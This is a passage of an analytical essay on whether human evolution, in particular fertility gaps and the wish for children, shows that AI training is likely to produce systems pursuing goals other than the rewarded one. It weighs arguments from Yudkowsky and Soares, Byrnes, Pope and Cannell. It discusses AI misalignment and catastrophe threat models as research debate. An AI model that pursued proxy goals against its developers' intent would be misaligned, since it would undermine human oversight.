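A country could have no fertility gap even if its people had an evolved wish for children, since people can completely satisfy an innate desire. The size of the gap measures how far people's circumstances differ from their wishes. To learn where the wish for children comes from, researchers have to look at who has it and when it appears.

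People want too few children to have a drive to maximise descendants, and Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right about this. But people could still have an evolved desire for a limited number of children, just as thirst is innate even though nobody wants to drink as much as possible.

The gap partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case. When someone like Beth decides against having a second child to keep her job, her wish for a child has given way to a wish for income, security or standing, which they would also call proxies. Even a direct desire for children does not reliably lead to children once the world offers more of the other things people want. This applies only to people who put another wish first, not to those who, like Anna, could not have the child they wanted.

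### From genes to trained networks

Byrnes separated several claims to try to work out how much of this carries over to AI. He thinks everyone agrees that a learning process which rewards something need not produce a mind that wants it, as with people who know what fitness is and still do not donate sperm. He thinks everyone also agrees that such a process can produce a mind that wants it, since surely someone somewhere understands fitness and sincerely tries to maximise it. The open question is whether a mind that wants something close to the rewarded thing will go on producing plenty of the rewarded thing. Byrnes thinks this sometimes works and often fails badly, especially for a mind able to reshape the world, because a measure that tracks a goal under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it when pushed to an extreme.

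*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts that selecting for one thing can produce something with other goals. The dispute is over whether evolution shows that this is *likely* in AI. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* finds that the book barely justifies this inference, and there are real differences between evolution and AI training.

Natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, by changing genes, and each brain then had to develop and learn for itself. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, more than 30,000 for each of the genome's 3 billion or so letters, so genes cannot set them one by one. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that what each generation learned was lost at death, so evolution could pass on only what was in the genes. Engineers, by contrast, adjust an AI network's weights directly, and the network keeps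 the changes. On this view, the genome resembles the design of an AI system before training, and nobody expects to instil values in an AI just by choosing its design.

For almost all of history, people could not aim at fitness because nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, is trained on millions of pages about kindness before engineers try to make it kind, so the engineers may be able to strengthen a concept it already has.

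People have understood the idea of a grandchild for as long as they have had words for relatives, and the number of surviving grandchildren is a much better guide to fitness than sexual desire or a taste for sweetness. If understanding a concept were enough for selection to make people value it, selection should have produced people who put grandchildren above everything else. Yet most people would be alarmed at the prospect of a hundred grandchildren, and they think more about a day's work or a good novel than about having any.

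Nobody knows why selection stopped short of making reproductive success itself a human goal, and the reason matters a great deal for AI. Genes may have no simple way to strengthen one particular idea in a brain, in which case engineers who work on the network directly face an easier task. Planning for grandchildren may have taken too much thought and gone wrong too often, so that simple urges did better. That reason might apply to AI systems with limited time to reason, and weaken as they improve. Or any search that builds on what already works may tend to accumulate rough motives near its target instead of replacing them with the target, in which case the same thing could happen in AI training.

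Byrnes and some of the commenters on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* think that a person's lifetime is a closer model of AI training than evolution is. The brain has built-in sources of reward, and experience shapes what the person comes to want. In Foster's nurture account, the reward is the enjoyment of babies and the learned goal is a child of one's own. That goal may keep a woman in fertility treatment for years with no baby to enjoy, when she could get the pleasant feeling more easily by babysitting every weekend. If the nurture account is right, learning can turn a simple reward into a stable and much more specific aim. That should worry engineers who expect a system to value exactly what they reward, but it also shows that the learned aim can be recognisably related to the reward.

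In a January 2025 review, Byrnes argued that human evolution is not a great analogy for building advanced AI, and he has suggested that it is mainly useful against the view that a trained system must want what it was rewarded for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating casualties in the Ukraine war from the average of past wars when reports from the war itself are available. Experiments on trained systems now provide similarly direct evidence, which deserves more weight than anything about birth rates. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that nobody can yet experiment on a system much more capable than people, and that humans are one of the few cases in which minds became far more powerful than they were under the conditions that shaped them.

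One reader asked Cannell whether it would be a success if a single superintelligent AI cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their number of direct descendants. Cannell said it would not, since he put the chance of a good outcome in a comparable case at between 50 and 90 per cent. He expects many AIs instead, each at least slightly inclined towards people, whose differing selfish aims would roughly cancel out. That works only if their errors are independent. Systems trained in similar ways on similar text might share errors, much as people in dozens of wealthy countries came to want about two children within a few decades of each other.
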